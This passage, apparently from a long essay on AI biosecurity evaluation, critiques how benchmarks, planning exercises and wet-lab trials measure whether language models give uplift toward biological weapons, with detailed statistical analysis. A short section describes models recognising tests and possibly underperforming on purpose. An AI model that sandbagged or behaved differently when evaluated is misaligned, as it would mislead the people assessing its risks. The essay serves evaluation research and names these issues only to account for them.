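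The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, makes a similar complaint about a 24-hour study that cost $10,000, in which Claude Opus 5 spent eight hours idle. He argues that no smart user would have let this happen, and that what matters is what such a user could get out of the model. An evaluator who wants to rule out a threat can't assume that every attacker would lack the skill to intervene, though some might.

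#### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer can look incapable. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 32 of the other 40 right. It scores 32% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. If the refused questions were the hardest ones and the model would have got 18 of them right, its real capability is 50%, so the first score is 18 points too low and the second is 30 points too high. Published tests use both methods. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero when they tested models alone on a long virology task, while Liu and colleagues left refusals out.

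Refusals can make a model's score hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another SecureBio benchmark, so its high score on the rest is weak evidence. SecureBio also found that when GPT-5.5 refused to help with Screening Evasion, it still usually submitted a partly correct answer. The best remedy is to test a version of the model without trained refusals, since attackers may find ways around them.

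#### Models that recognize a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This matters most for tests of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, does not show that the model is reliable. It says readers should consider that result together with the findings on test recognition.

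A model might underperform on purpose in a capability test. SecureBio describes this possibility as an increasingly relevant source of uncertainty that nobody has conclusively resolved. A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself lower its score, so evaluators need to find out whether that suspicion changes its answers.

#### What a low or a high score supports

Weak elicitation, refusals counted as failures and deliberate underperformance all make a model look less capable than it is, so they weaken rule-out inferences. Leaked answers mainly weaken rule-in inferences. SecureBio's essay still describes ruling out as an important use of benchmarks, because a model that does badly despite good elicitation, and clearly lacks certain knowledge, is less likely to pose the corresponding threat. The essay adds that a mistaken reassurance would be far worse than a false alarm.

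This argument is sound, but it now applies mostly to smaller or older models, because leading models no longer do badly on these tests. For the strongest models, a high score is still not enough to conclude that they have the dangerous capability. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. A developer who does this before testing can't decide afterwards that a test was never meant to be reassuring, or that a worrying score says nothing about the capability.

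### Trials of written plans

Planning exercises add human participants. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by the research organization RAND in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts judged how workable the plans were. Plans made with a model scored 0.94 times as high as the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

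OpenAI ran a trial in the same year with 100 participants, half biology experts and half students. It randomly assigned them to use the internet with or without GPT-4, and graders scored their written answers to questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Scores were 1.15 times as high with GPT-4, again not a statistically significant difference. OpenAI later used a similar design to test GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o* system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, experts and novices got help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version that answered risky questions without refusing.

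Neither of the first two results showed that the models were harmless. With 15 teams, one unusually good plan can move the average a long way. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend *equivalence testing* for results like these. The evaluator decides in advance how much uplift would be tolerable, say a ratio of up to 1.5, and claims safety only if the whole confidence interval falls within the chosen limits. A small trial will usually fail this test even if the model gives no uplift, and it should, because it provides too little evidence to support a claim of safety.

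#### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic's trials found larger effects, with ratios of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, both released in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, describes the Opus 4 trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed list of criteria. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reported this trial alongside written tests and open-ended testing by experts, and the company used all this evidence together to decide which safeguards to apply.

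Groups this small give only a rough estimate of the ratio. Suppose that nine people without a model average 24%, nine people with one average 60%, and scores typically lie about 18 points from their group's average. The ratio is 2.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 4. Some uplift is fairly certain, but the difference between a ratio of 2.1 for one model and 2.5 for the next could easily be due to chance.

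A ratio of plan scores also has a maximum. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a ratio of 5. But if the comparison group averages 25% on a scale that ends at 100%, the ratio can't exceed 4, even if every plan made with the model's help is perfect. An absolute score or a number of workable plans would be a better way to set the danger level for plan scores.

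Outsiders can't easily check these trials. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 4 trial as potentially valuable, but say its value may be limited if third parties cannot scrutinize the method. The Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose first trial was by then over a year old.

Anthropic has since moved to more specialized tasks. One of its later system cards lists a virology uplift trial, and the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a Creative Biology Uplift Trial.

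Anthropic's concern has also shifted towards people who already have skills or resources. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up people with expertise. It thought a version of the more capable Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Planning trials with novices provide little evidence about skilled or well-resourced people, who may need help with different problems.

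### Novices with several models

In their trial, Zhang and colleagues had participants answer difficult biology questions and do programming tasks instead of planning an attack. They report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio, because the interval reported with it is for one. Odds compare successes with failures, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, which fits the reported rise from about 5% to over 17%. The risk ratio, which compares the success rates directly, is therefore about 3.5, which is still very large.

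The gains varied by task. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score was 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On Fragment Design from ABC-Bench, the average rose from 0.167 to 0.778. Everyone in both groups scored zero on Screening Evasion, so this task could not have revealed a small uplift.

Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design task, was the only benchmark where models did not help. The comparison group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone received the key research paper at the start, and the researchers think this removed much of the models' advantage because participants did not have to find the paper themselves. If they are right, evaluators can hide uplift by giving participants what the model would have provided. However, the result is weak evidence because only about 15 people did the task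 and their instructions accidentally left out one required part.

#### Two trials in one

The 57 participants were split across different experiments. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the written questions from six benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, in a fixed order. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single long computer task.

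Alternating between conditions compares each participant with themselves, so one gifted participant can't skew the result. But the order was fixed rather than random, and participants picked their tasks from a shared list. They could tell which condition came next and might have saved questions that looked easy for one condition. They may also have learned things from the models that helped them on later tasks without one, which would make the measured uplift too small. Neither problem is likely to explain a rise from 5% to 28%.

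The small number of participants is a bigger limitation. The study's design allows for nearly 400 attempts at written questions, but all from the same ten people. That many answers can show quite precisely how much the models helped those ten, but not how much they would help other people. The computer tasks had about 15 participants each, or seven or eight per condition.

Some participants were also not typical novices. Several had experience testing language models or writing instructions for them, and one mentioned past laboratory work in their notes. Most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, but an attacker would presumably try harder than they did.

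Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts. But the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison therefore shows that novices with a model and plenty of time can match experts who have no model and much less time.

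#### When the model does better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a trial should test people alone, the model alone, and both together. Without testing the model alone, nobody can tell whether the people added anything or only passed on the model's answers. They propose a *synergy ratio*, which divides the joint score by the higher of the two solo scores. A ratio below 1 means that people and model together scored lower than the better of the two did alone.

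Zhang and colleagues' figures allow this calculation for four benchmarks. On all four, models alone outscored novices alone, so the model's score is the one to divide by:

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Model alone | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 (best model) | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 1.00 |
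| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | 1.32 |

On the molecular biology test, novices scored only about half of what they could have by copying the best model's answers. They did not know which model was best, and about half of those with access to models expressed doubt about which one to believe.

The researchers suggest that people add the most on open-ended questions, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The evidence for this is thin. The study used only 18 questions from the exam, and the novices' score of 0.278 matches five right answers. With four, they would have tied with the best model. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions online.

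Where the model did better alone than participants did with its help, a more skilful user would probably have gained more from it than the average participant. Longer sessions might also increase the measured uplift, since participants with models improved over time on most benchmarks, while the comparison group barely improved.

A written test also rewards people for trusting the model, because the model can produce the whole answer. But in a laboratory, the model can't do the physical work, and someone who follows bad advice without noticing may lose weeks. Participants were overconfident even on the written questions. When they said they were 100% sure, those with models scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%.

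The researchers used a language model to check whether participants with access to models mentioned trouble with refusals in their written comments, and 89.6% did not. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, writes in its summary that nearly 90% of participants indicated "no meaningful barriers", but some may have met refusals without mentioning them. Still, refusals didn't prevent a large improvement in scores.

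### What a graded plan can show about carrying it out

A good plan shows that a person and a model can together find the right information, put the steps in a sensible order and foresee some of the problems. This matters because an attacker who chooses a hopeless route will fail unless something corrects the mistake. If specialists find that people given a model and plenty of time still choose hopeless routes, that is some evidence against uplift for similar people.

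Adding up points for each step is a poor way to measure whether a plan would work. Suppose a plan needs ten steps, all essential, and a model raises the average number of correct steps from four to eight. The score doubles, but a plan with two wrong steps still doesn't work.

The score can also understate the change. Suppose people have a 60% chance of getting each of the ten steps right without a model and 90% with one. The average score rises by half. But if the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right rises almost 60-fold, from 0.6% to 35%. Graders would give more useful information if they also reported how many plans contained no fatal mistake.

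It is also unclear whether a plan reflects the participant's knowledge or the model's. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with models were longer, more often had numbered steps and were slightly less clear, and the researchers concluded that these answers often included text written by the model. Anthropic's trial, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, compared people with and without access to the model. Without plans written by the model alone for comparison, the trial can't distinguish what participants learned from what they copied.

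Carrying out a plan takes steady hands, suitable equipment and the experience to notice when a result looks wrong, none of which a document can supply. This is one reason to expect models to help less in the laboratory than on paper, as laboratory trials have generally found. But a planning trial also misses some of the help a model could give, because an attacker could keep asking it questions during the work, show it what had happened and correct the plan. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models helped participants correct major errors more often, although only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help.

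Evaluators could at least use harmless projects to check graders' opinions. A commenter on SecureBio's essay suggested having people write a laboratory protocol with or without a model's help, then having a trusted practitioner try it. If plans with higher scores succeeded more often, evaluators would have reason to trust this kind of grading. But a skilled practitioner might fix a bad plan without mentioning it, or succeed with a good plan that its author could not have carried out.

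## Laboratory trials with harmless materials

Until 2026, the public studies of novices using AI models in a laboratory were small, short or both. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week trial with 153 participants. Participants with AI models finished the work no more often than those without them, but hardly anyone in either group finished, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

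### How the trial worked

Four in five participants were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

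The scientists who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. Each participant handed in samples under a code name, and the team shuffled the samples from both groups together before testing them.

The five tasks were handling tiny amounts of liquid (micropipetting), growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing an adeno-associated virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The virus can't reproduce by itself. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, writes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

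The researchers decided before the trial began that their *primary outcome*, the main test of whether models helped, would be completing all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Someone who failed any of them could not make a virus from start to finish.

### What participants completed

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with model access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

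| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

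Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit (P = 0.059). Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four for those without models. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

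That last result needs some caution. People chose whether to keep attending after they had been randomly assigned, so those who kept coming in one group may have differed from those who kept coming in the other. The researchers also ran tests on several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and they used one-sided tests, which assess only whether models helped and produce smaller P values when the result is in that direction.

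Participants with models did no better on the primary outcome because of cloning. All participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who produced the virus needed only cloning to complete all three core tasks. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, and four of them also completed cloning. Without models, nine people produced the virus, and five of them also completed cloning. Models may have helped with cell culture and virus production but not with cloning, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

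After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% *credible interval*, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

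Pooling gives a more precise estimate because it uses the tasks that many people completed to learn about the tasks that few did. But it relies on effects being fairly similar across tasks, and the researchers chose the method after the main analysis proved too weak. The upper limit of 2.62 also applies to a single task. In a project that requires success on three independent tasks, multiplying the success rate on each by 1.42 would multiply the overall success rate by 2.9.

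### Why 153 people were too few

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. From pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% would do so with them. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power, and about 14 people would succeed without models and 31 with them. The actual numbers were five and four. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters and experts, who were also too optimistic, at 12% and 27%.

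The researchers had assumed that 53% of the internet group, which worked without models, would complete the cell culture task, and 55% did. Their other two assumptions were much too high. They had assumed that 58.5% would complete cloning and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did.

Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would have needed roughly 350 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with the planned 90% power.

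The trial ruled out the effect it was designed to detect if that effect is expressed as a difference, but not if it is expressed as a ratio. The assumed difference was 21.6 percentage points, which is above the confidence interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points. The assumed risk ratio was 2.1, which is well within the confidence interval for that ratio.

This matters when an evaluator applies the result to a weapon. If the target task is much harder than the proxy, very few people will succeed at it, and a percentage-point difference measured on the proxy won't apply to it. The evaluator would instead have to assume that the ratio of success rates stays the same, and the trial provides little information about that ratio.

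### Progress through intermediate steps

Because so few people finished, the researchers also looked at how far everyone got. They divided every task except micropipetting into steps, 22 in all. A larger share of people with models than people without them reached each step, except the completion of cloning. For each task, the researchers estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further.

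The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who reach a late step have usually passed the earlier ones. A group that gets ahead early therefore tends to stay ahead, even if the model gives no further help. Some steps also measure only whether a person started the task or asked for materials. Still, getting started is an obstacle for a novice, and the researchers argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. An attacker with more than eight weeks might finish. But the bevacizumab trials showed that a better intermediate result does not always lead to a better final outcome.

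Hong and colleagues had also registered a *milestone* for each task in advance, a partial success well on the way to completion. The milestones act as surrogates inside the trial, so it is possible to check them against what they stand for:

| Task | Reached the milestone (internet alone / with models) | Completed the task (internet alone / with models) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 / 58 | 42 / 53 |
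| Molecular cloning | 18 / 22 | 14 / 12 |
| Virus production | 10 / 10 | 9 / 14 |
| RNA quantification | 7 / 14 | 5 / 8 |

In cloning, more people with models reached the milestone but fewer completed the task. In virus production, the groups tied on the milestone, but more people with models completed the task. At least four of them must have done so without reaching the milestone, so it was not a necessary step. This may be because the researchers relaxed the criterion for completing this task after the trial, having supplied too little material for participants to meet the original one. They made the change before they knew who was in which group.

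An evaluator who saw only the milestones would have expected models to help with cloning and make no difference to virus production. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't prove the milestones are bad surrogates. But they give no reason to treat progress as the same as success, even within a single trial.

### How much of the failure was due to bad advice

One of the cloning steps turned out to be misleading for another reason. In the original data, 56 participants with access to models asked for the correct materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the physical work had stopped the other 44. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, who read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks.

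Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Of the 60 people who had asked for any materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used a method that could not work. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the physical work. The 12 who did were 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56. The 41% may overstate how easy the physical work was, since people who chose correctly may also have been more able in other ways.

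Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, so models could in principle have done it well. But Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often gave wrong answers about which pieces to choose, and that people with models asked for materials sooner than people without them but were no more likely to get them right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better.

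Some commentators had read the trial as proof that a lack of hands-on skill keeps novices from doing this work. If that were the whole explanation, the result might hold for many generations of models, whereas failures caused by bad advice may disappear with the next model. But the reanalysis does not show that novices with a 2026 model would complete the tasks more often, because they would still have to do the physical work.

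Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable link.

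### What the researchers say the trial left out

Besides the ready-made laboratory and the separation of the tasks, Hong and colleagues name several other ways in which the trial was simpler than a real project, or hard to apply to one:

- Some tasks, especially cloning, were simpler than the real work.
- Participants chose which tasks to attempt, some tasks opened only after others were complete, and tasks became available at different times. The result for a single task therefore reflects these conditions as well as the effect of the models.
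- Nobody had built extra tools around the models, such as easier interfaces or links to laboratory automation.
- Models specialized in biology have appeared since the trial, and people's skill in using AI is likely to change.

The researchers therefore warn against concluding that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project of this kind without more expertise or resources.

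### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports the proinsulin trial at Los Alamos, which was much smaller. Its ten participants were all employees without laboratory experience, and each had two attempts. Five of them had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet and ChatGPT | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
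| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory test detected proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

The results from the same ten people thus give a ratio of 3.0, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the outcome. Even the largest gap is weak evidence, because if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still put its users at least that far ahead about one time in four.

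The expert's guidance between attempts may have helped narrow the gap, because telling people what went wrong is part of what the model is supposed to do.

The researchers present the study mainly as a lesson in how to design the next one. They propose five criteria for a good laboratory proxy, in order of importance:

- **Safe:** it involves no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake could create any.
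- **Resolving:** few people, or none, can complete it without AI.
- **Representative:** it resembles a procedure that the person described in the threat model would use.
- **Segmented:** it consists of separate parts, and people can attempt a later part even if they failed an earlier one.
- **Objective:** the results depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement.

### Why no proxy meets all five criteria

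Making a trial safer can make it less representative. Active Site's trial used a virus that can't reproduce, and the researchers deliberately chose unrelated, harmless materials for the different tasks. This protected participants and the public, but it meant nobody carried a single product through the whole workflow.

The criterion that a proxy should be resolving is meant to avoid a *ceiling effect*, in which so many people succeed without AI that a model has little room to help. Three of the five people without ChatGPT finished the Los Alamos task, so the risk ratio would have been only 1.7 even if everyone with ChatGPT had finished. In the larger trial, 78% of the people without models succeeded at micropipetting, so the highest possible ratio was 1.3.

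A task can also be so hard that few people succeed in either group, which is called a *floor effect*. Only 6.6% of people completed the three core tasks in Active Site's trial without models, which made the tasks about as resolving as the Los Alamos researchers could want. But few people succeeded with models either, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. Even if none of the 77 people with models had succeeded, their true success rate could still have been as high as 4%. A very hard task is therefore good for detecting a model that helps enormously, but bad for ruling out one that helps a little.

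Evaluators therefore need tasks of the right difficulty, but they can't easily identify them in advance. The Los Alamos task was too easy and the core tasks in Cambridge were too hard, even though both teams had tried out their tasks beforehand. The right difficulty also changes as models improve.

The Los Alamos researchers suggest choosing a task that fits the threat model and then making it harder, for instance by allowing less time, leaving out ingredients or mislabelling samples. This might solve the ceiling problem, but it makes the proxy less representative unless an attacker would face similar obstacles. A model that is good at spotting mislabelled samples would look dangerous in such a trial even if that skill didn't matter for the target task.

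Segmenting the task is probably the best protection against both effects, because a trial with easy and hard parts is likely to include some of moderate difficulty. In Active Site's trial, cell culture was the only such task, and it gave the clearest result. Segmentation also makes a trial somewhat less realistic. The researchers gave participants the DNA they needed, so they could produce the virus without having completed cloning. An attacker who failed at one stage could not count on anybody to supply the missing product.

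Objectivity is easier to achieve, but an objective record can still measure the wrong thing. Whether someone asked for the correct materials was a matter of fact, but it was weak evidence of what they went on to use.

### Describing uplift or testing for it

The Los Alamos researchers doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use a model and what mistakes they make.

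In an early version of the study, volunteers could talk to ChatGPT and show it their work on camera. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The researchers could observe these problems without a large sample, and a success rate would not have revealed them. Based on these observations, they suggest having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment as a safeguard.

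But studies can account for differences between people by recruiting more of them and assigning them at random, so these differences are no reason to give up on measuring the effect. The researchers agree that larger studies are better. As a rule of thumb, if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest giving at least 100 people access to the model to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. It is unclear why an attacker's persistence should determine how rare an uplift the study must detect. A group of 100 people would also give only a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred event at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

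*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues for larger trials, because a trial with too little power can miss a real effect, suggest one that doesn't exist, or give an estimate too imprecise to use. It also sets a stricter standard for claiming a new causal effect, a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Under that standard, with an ordinary two-sided test, Active Site's trial would have needed about 140 people per group to detect even the large effect it was planned around. The paper does discourage yes-or-no verdicts, as the Los Alamos researchers do, and recommends reporting the size of an effect with its confidence interval.

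Detailed description is the better way to learn how a model helps or misleads people, but a rule-out inference needs an upper limit on the uplift, which only a trial with enough participants can provide. A large trial can also supply the description if the researchers keep good records. Active Site had saved the conversations and notebooks, so SecureBio and RAND could trace the failures in cloning more than a year after the trial ended.

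The drawback is time more than money. Luca Righetti, a senior author of Active Site's trial, writes in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a written benchmark. But the trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running.

Righetti proposes a large trial about every six months to check the written tests that developers run on each new model. He points out that letting participants use another model adds little cost. But if participants can switch freely between models, as they could in Active Site's trial, evaluators can't tell from the result which model helped. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend running a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium. They would then use the points where models helped people to build a test that evaluators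 could run cheaply on later models.

### Other laboratory trials

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a more worrying result than Active Site's, but with much less detail. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how many novices would have succeeded without a model. Persistent people may also both ask more questions and succeed more often, so the link between heavier use and success may not show that the model helped.

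OpenAI has tested a model's ability to improve a common method of joining pieces of DNA, which it chose because researchers can control the ingredients closely and measure the result clearly. Such a study can be safe and objective, but it is more relevant to what skilled scientists might gain from AI than to whether beginners could do the work. Righetti expects trials with skilled teams to be considerably harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is difficult to define when a team is attempting something new.

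Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI company was in the early stages of laboratory trials in November 2026. The trial it reports was a planning exercise in which participants had five hours to plan how to rebuild a virus that could serve as a weapon, using either Reflection's Beam model or a competing model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the exercise did not test laboratory skill, that the sample was small and that one result was a significant outlier, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The design cannot support that conclusion because every participant had a model, so the exercise could compare the two models with each other but not with the internet.

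Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models improve, and thinks it could extend the method to more experienced people, such as doctoral students, and to other skills, such as chemical synthesis. The first trial provides a realistic success rate for planning the next one. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift a future trial might find. If 6.6% of people again succeed without models, a trial of the same size would have a good chance of detecting a gain that large, but well under a 50% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

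## Where proxy and outcome have both been measured

In 2025, two groups of researchers gave novices much the same AI models. Zhang and colleagues tested them on written and computer tasks, and found that the models multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16. Hong and colleagues tested them on laboratory work, and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. If results on written and computer tasks reliably predicted laboratory results, evaluators could run the cheaper written and computer studies and infer the laboratory results from them. One pair of figures can't establish that, and these two are hard to compare.

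### Paper tasks and laboratory work in biology

The 4.16 is an odds ratio and the 1.42 is a risk ratio, which depends heavily on how many people succeed without help. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so no model could have raised that rate by a factor of more than 1.8. Zhang and colleagues' comparison group got only about 5% of answers right, which left room for a factor of 20. It is fairer to apply the odds ratio of 4.16 to the success rates that Hong and colleagues observed without models:

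| Laboratory task | Internet alone | With models | With models, if the odds had risen 4.16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 94% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 84% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 48% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 36% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 23% |

On all five tasks, models helped less in the laboratory than the paper tasks would suggest, so arithmetic alone does not explain the gap. Chance could explain some of it, because the results for single tasks are imprecise.

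The studies also differed in who took part and what counted as success. Few of the ten people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions had any scientific training, while half of the laboratory participants were studying a biological subject. Laboratory participants could also keep trying for weeks, so those without models had time to learn from their failures and catch up. This may have happened in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner but the final difference between the groups was modest.

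*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and infers that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the details of the laboratory trial very well. The models helped most clearly with cell culture, which is physical work that the researchers had expected novices to find hard without a teacher. The models did not help with cloning, where many people failed to choose the right pieces of DNA, a step that needs no manual skill.

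Hong and colleagues suggest that who asks the question matters. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice can pass such a question on to a model unchanged. But at a laboratory bench, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it to the model.

Liu and colleagues made a closer comparison by moving their robot-programming task from simulation to a real robot. An assistant sent the model any error messages and photographs of the robot's work surface, and the model did better than it had in simulation. But the researchers had chosen this model partly for its high simulation score, so the experiment can't show whether a low-scoring model would have done worse.

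### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio proposes a search for *correlates of uplift*, named after vaccines' correlates of protection. Researchers would run a few large trials, keep detailed records of how people used the models, and look for benchmark questions that test the same abilities. If one model helped participants avoid a common mistake and another did not, a good benchmark would also distinguish between the two models. Evaluators could then run the benchmark on each new model before its release instead of repeating the trials.

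Vaccaro and colleagues put their proposal to forecast uplift from written tests into a formula, in which U is the uplift ratio and each BM is a benchmark score:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each β is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on that benchmark. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials and then enter a new model's scores.

There are far too few trials to reliably measure how benchmark scores correlate with uplift. In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks, five of which gave a ratio. With five trials, the observed correlation has to be about 0.88 before researchers can tell it from zero. If the true correlation were 0.5, they would need about 29 trials for an 80% chance of detecting it. At two large trials a year, that would take over 14 years, though it would take less time if each trial tested several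 models separately.

The few existing ratios are also inconsistent. According to the same list, Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when people used it to draft plans, and 1.5 for the same model when the company ran such an exercise again for Claude Opus 4. The model's benchmark scores had not changed, so no choice of benchmarks could explain the difference. Adding the two biology studies from 2025 would not help much, because participants in both could use several models, and it is unclear which models' scores to use.

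Vaccaro and colleagues would also accept quite weak proxies. They suggest an R² above 0.25 in one place and a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06, in another. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero would take about 120 pairs of tasks, with two trials for each.

Even a regression with enough data could fail for the newest models. SecureBio warns that a model's usefulness may jump when it crosses some threshold, as happened with programming agents, and that it may be impossible to predict where the thresholds lie in biology. A regression fitted to weaker models would miss such a jump. Developers would also have a reason to keep scores low once regulators relied on them.

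A reader's comment on SecureBio's essay describes a more modest use for a single trial. Researchers can find the failures that bad advice caused, check whether a newer model gives better advice, and judge whether better advice would have changed the result. SecureBio and RAND have done the first two steps for the cloning task, but the third is still guesswork. With only one or two trials, this method is more useful than a regression because it identifies particular abilities that a benchmark should test.

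### Medical advice to the public

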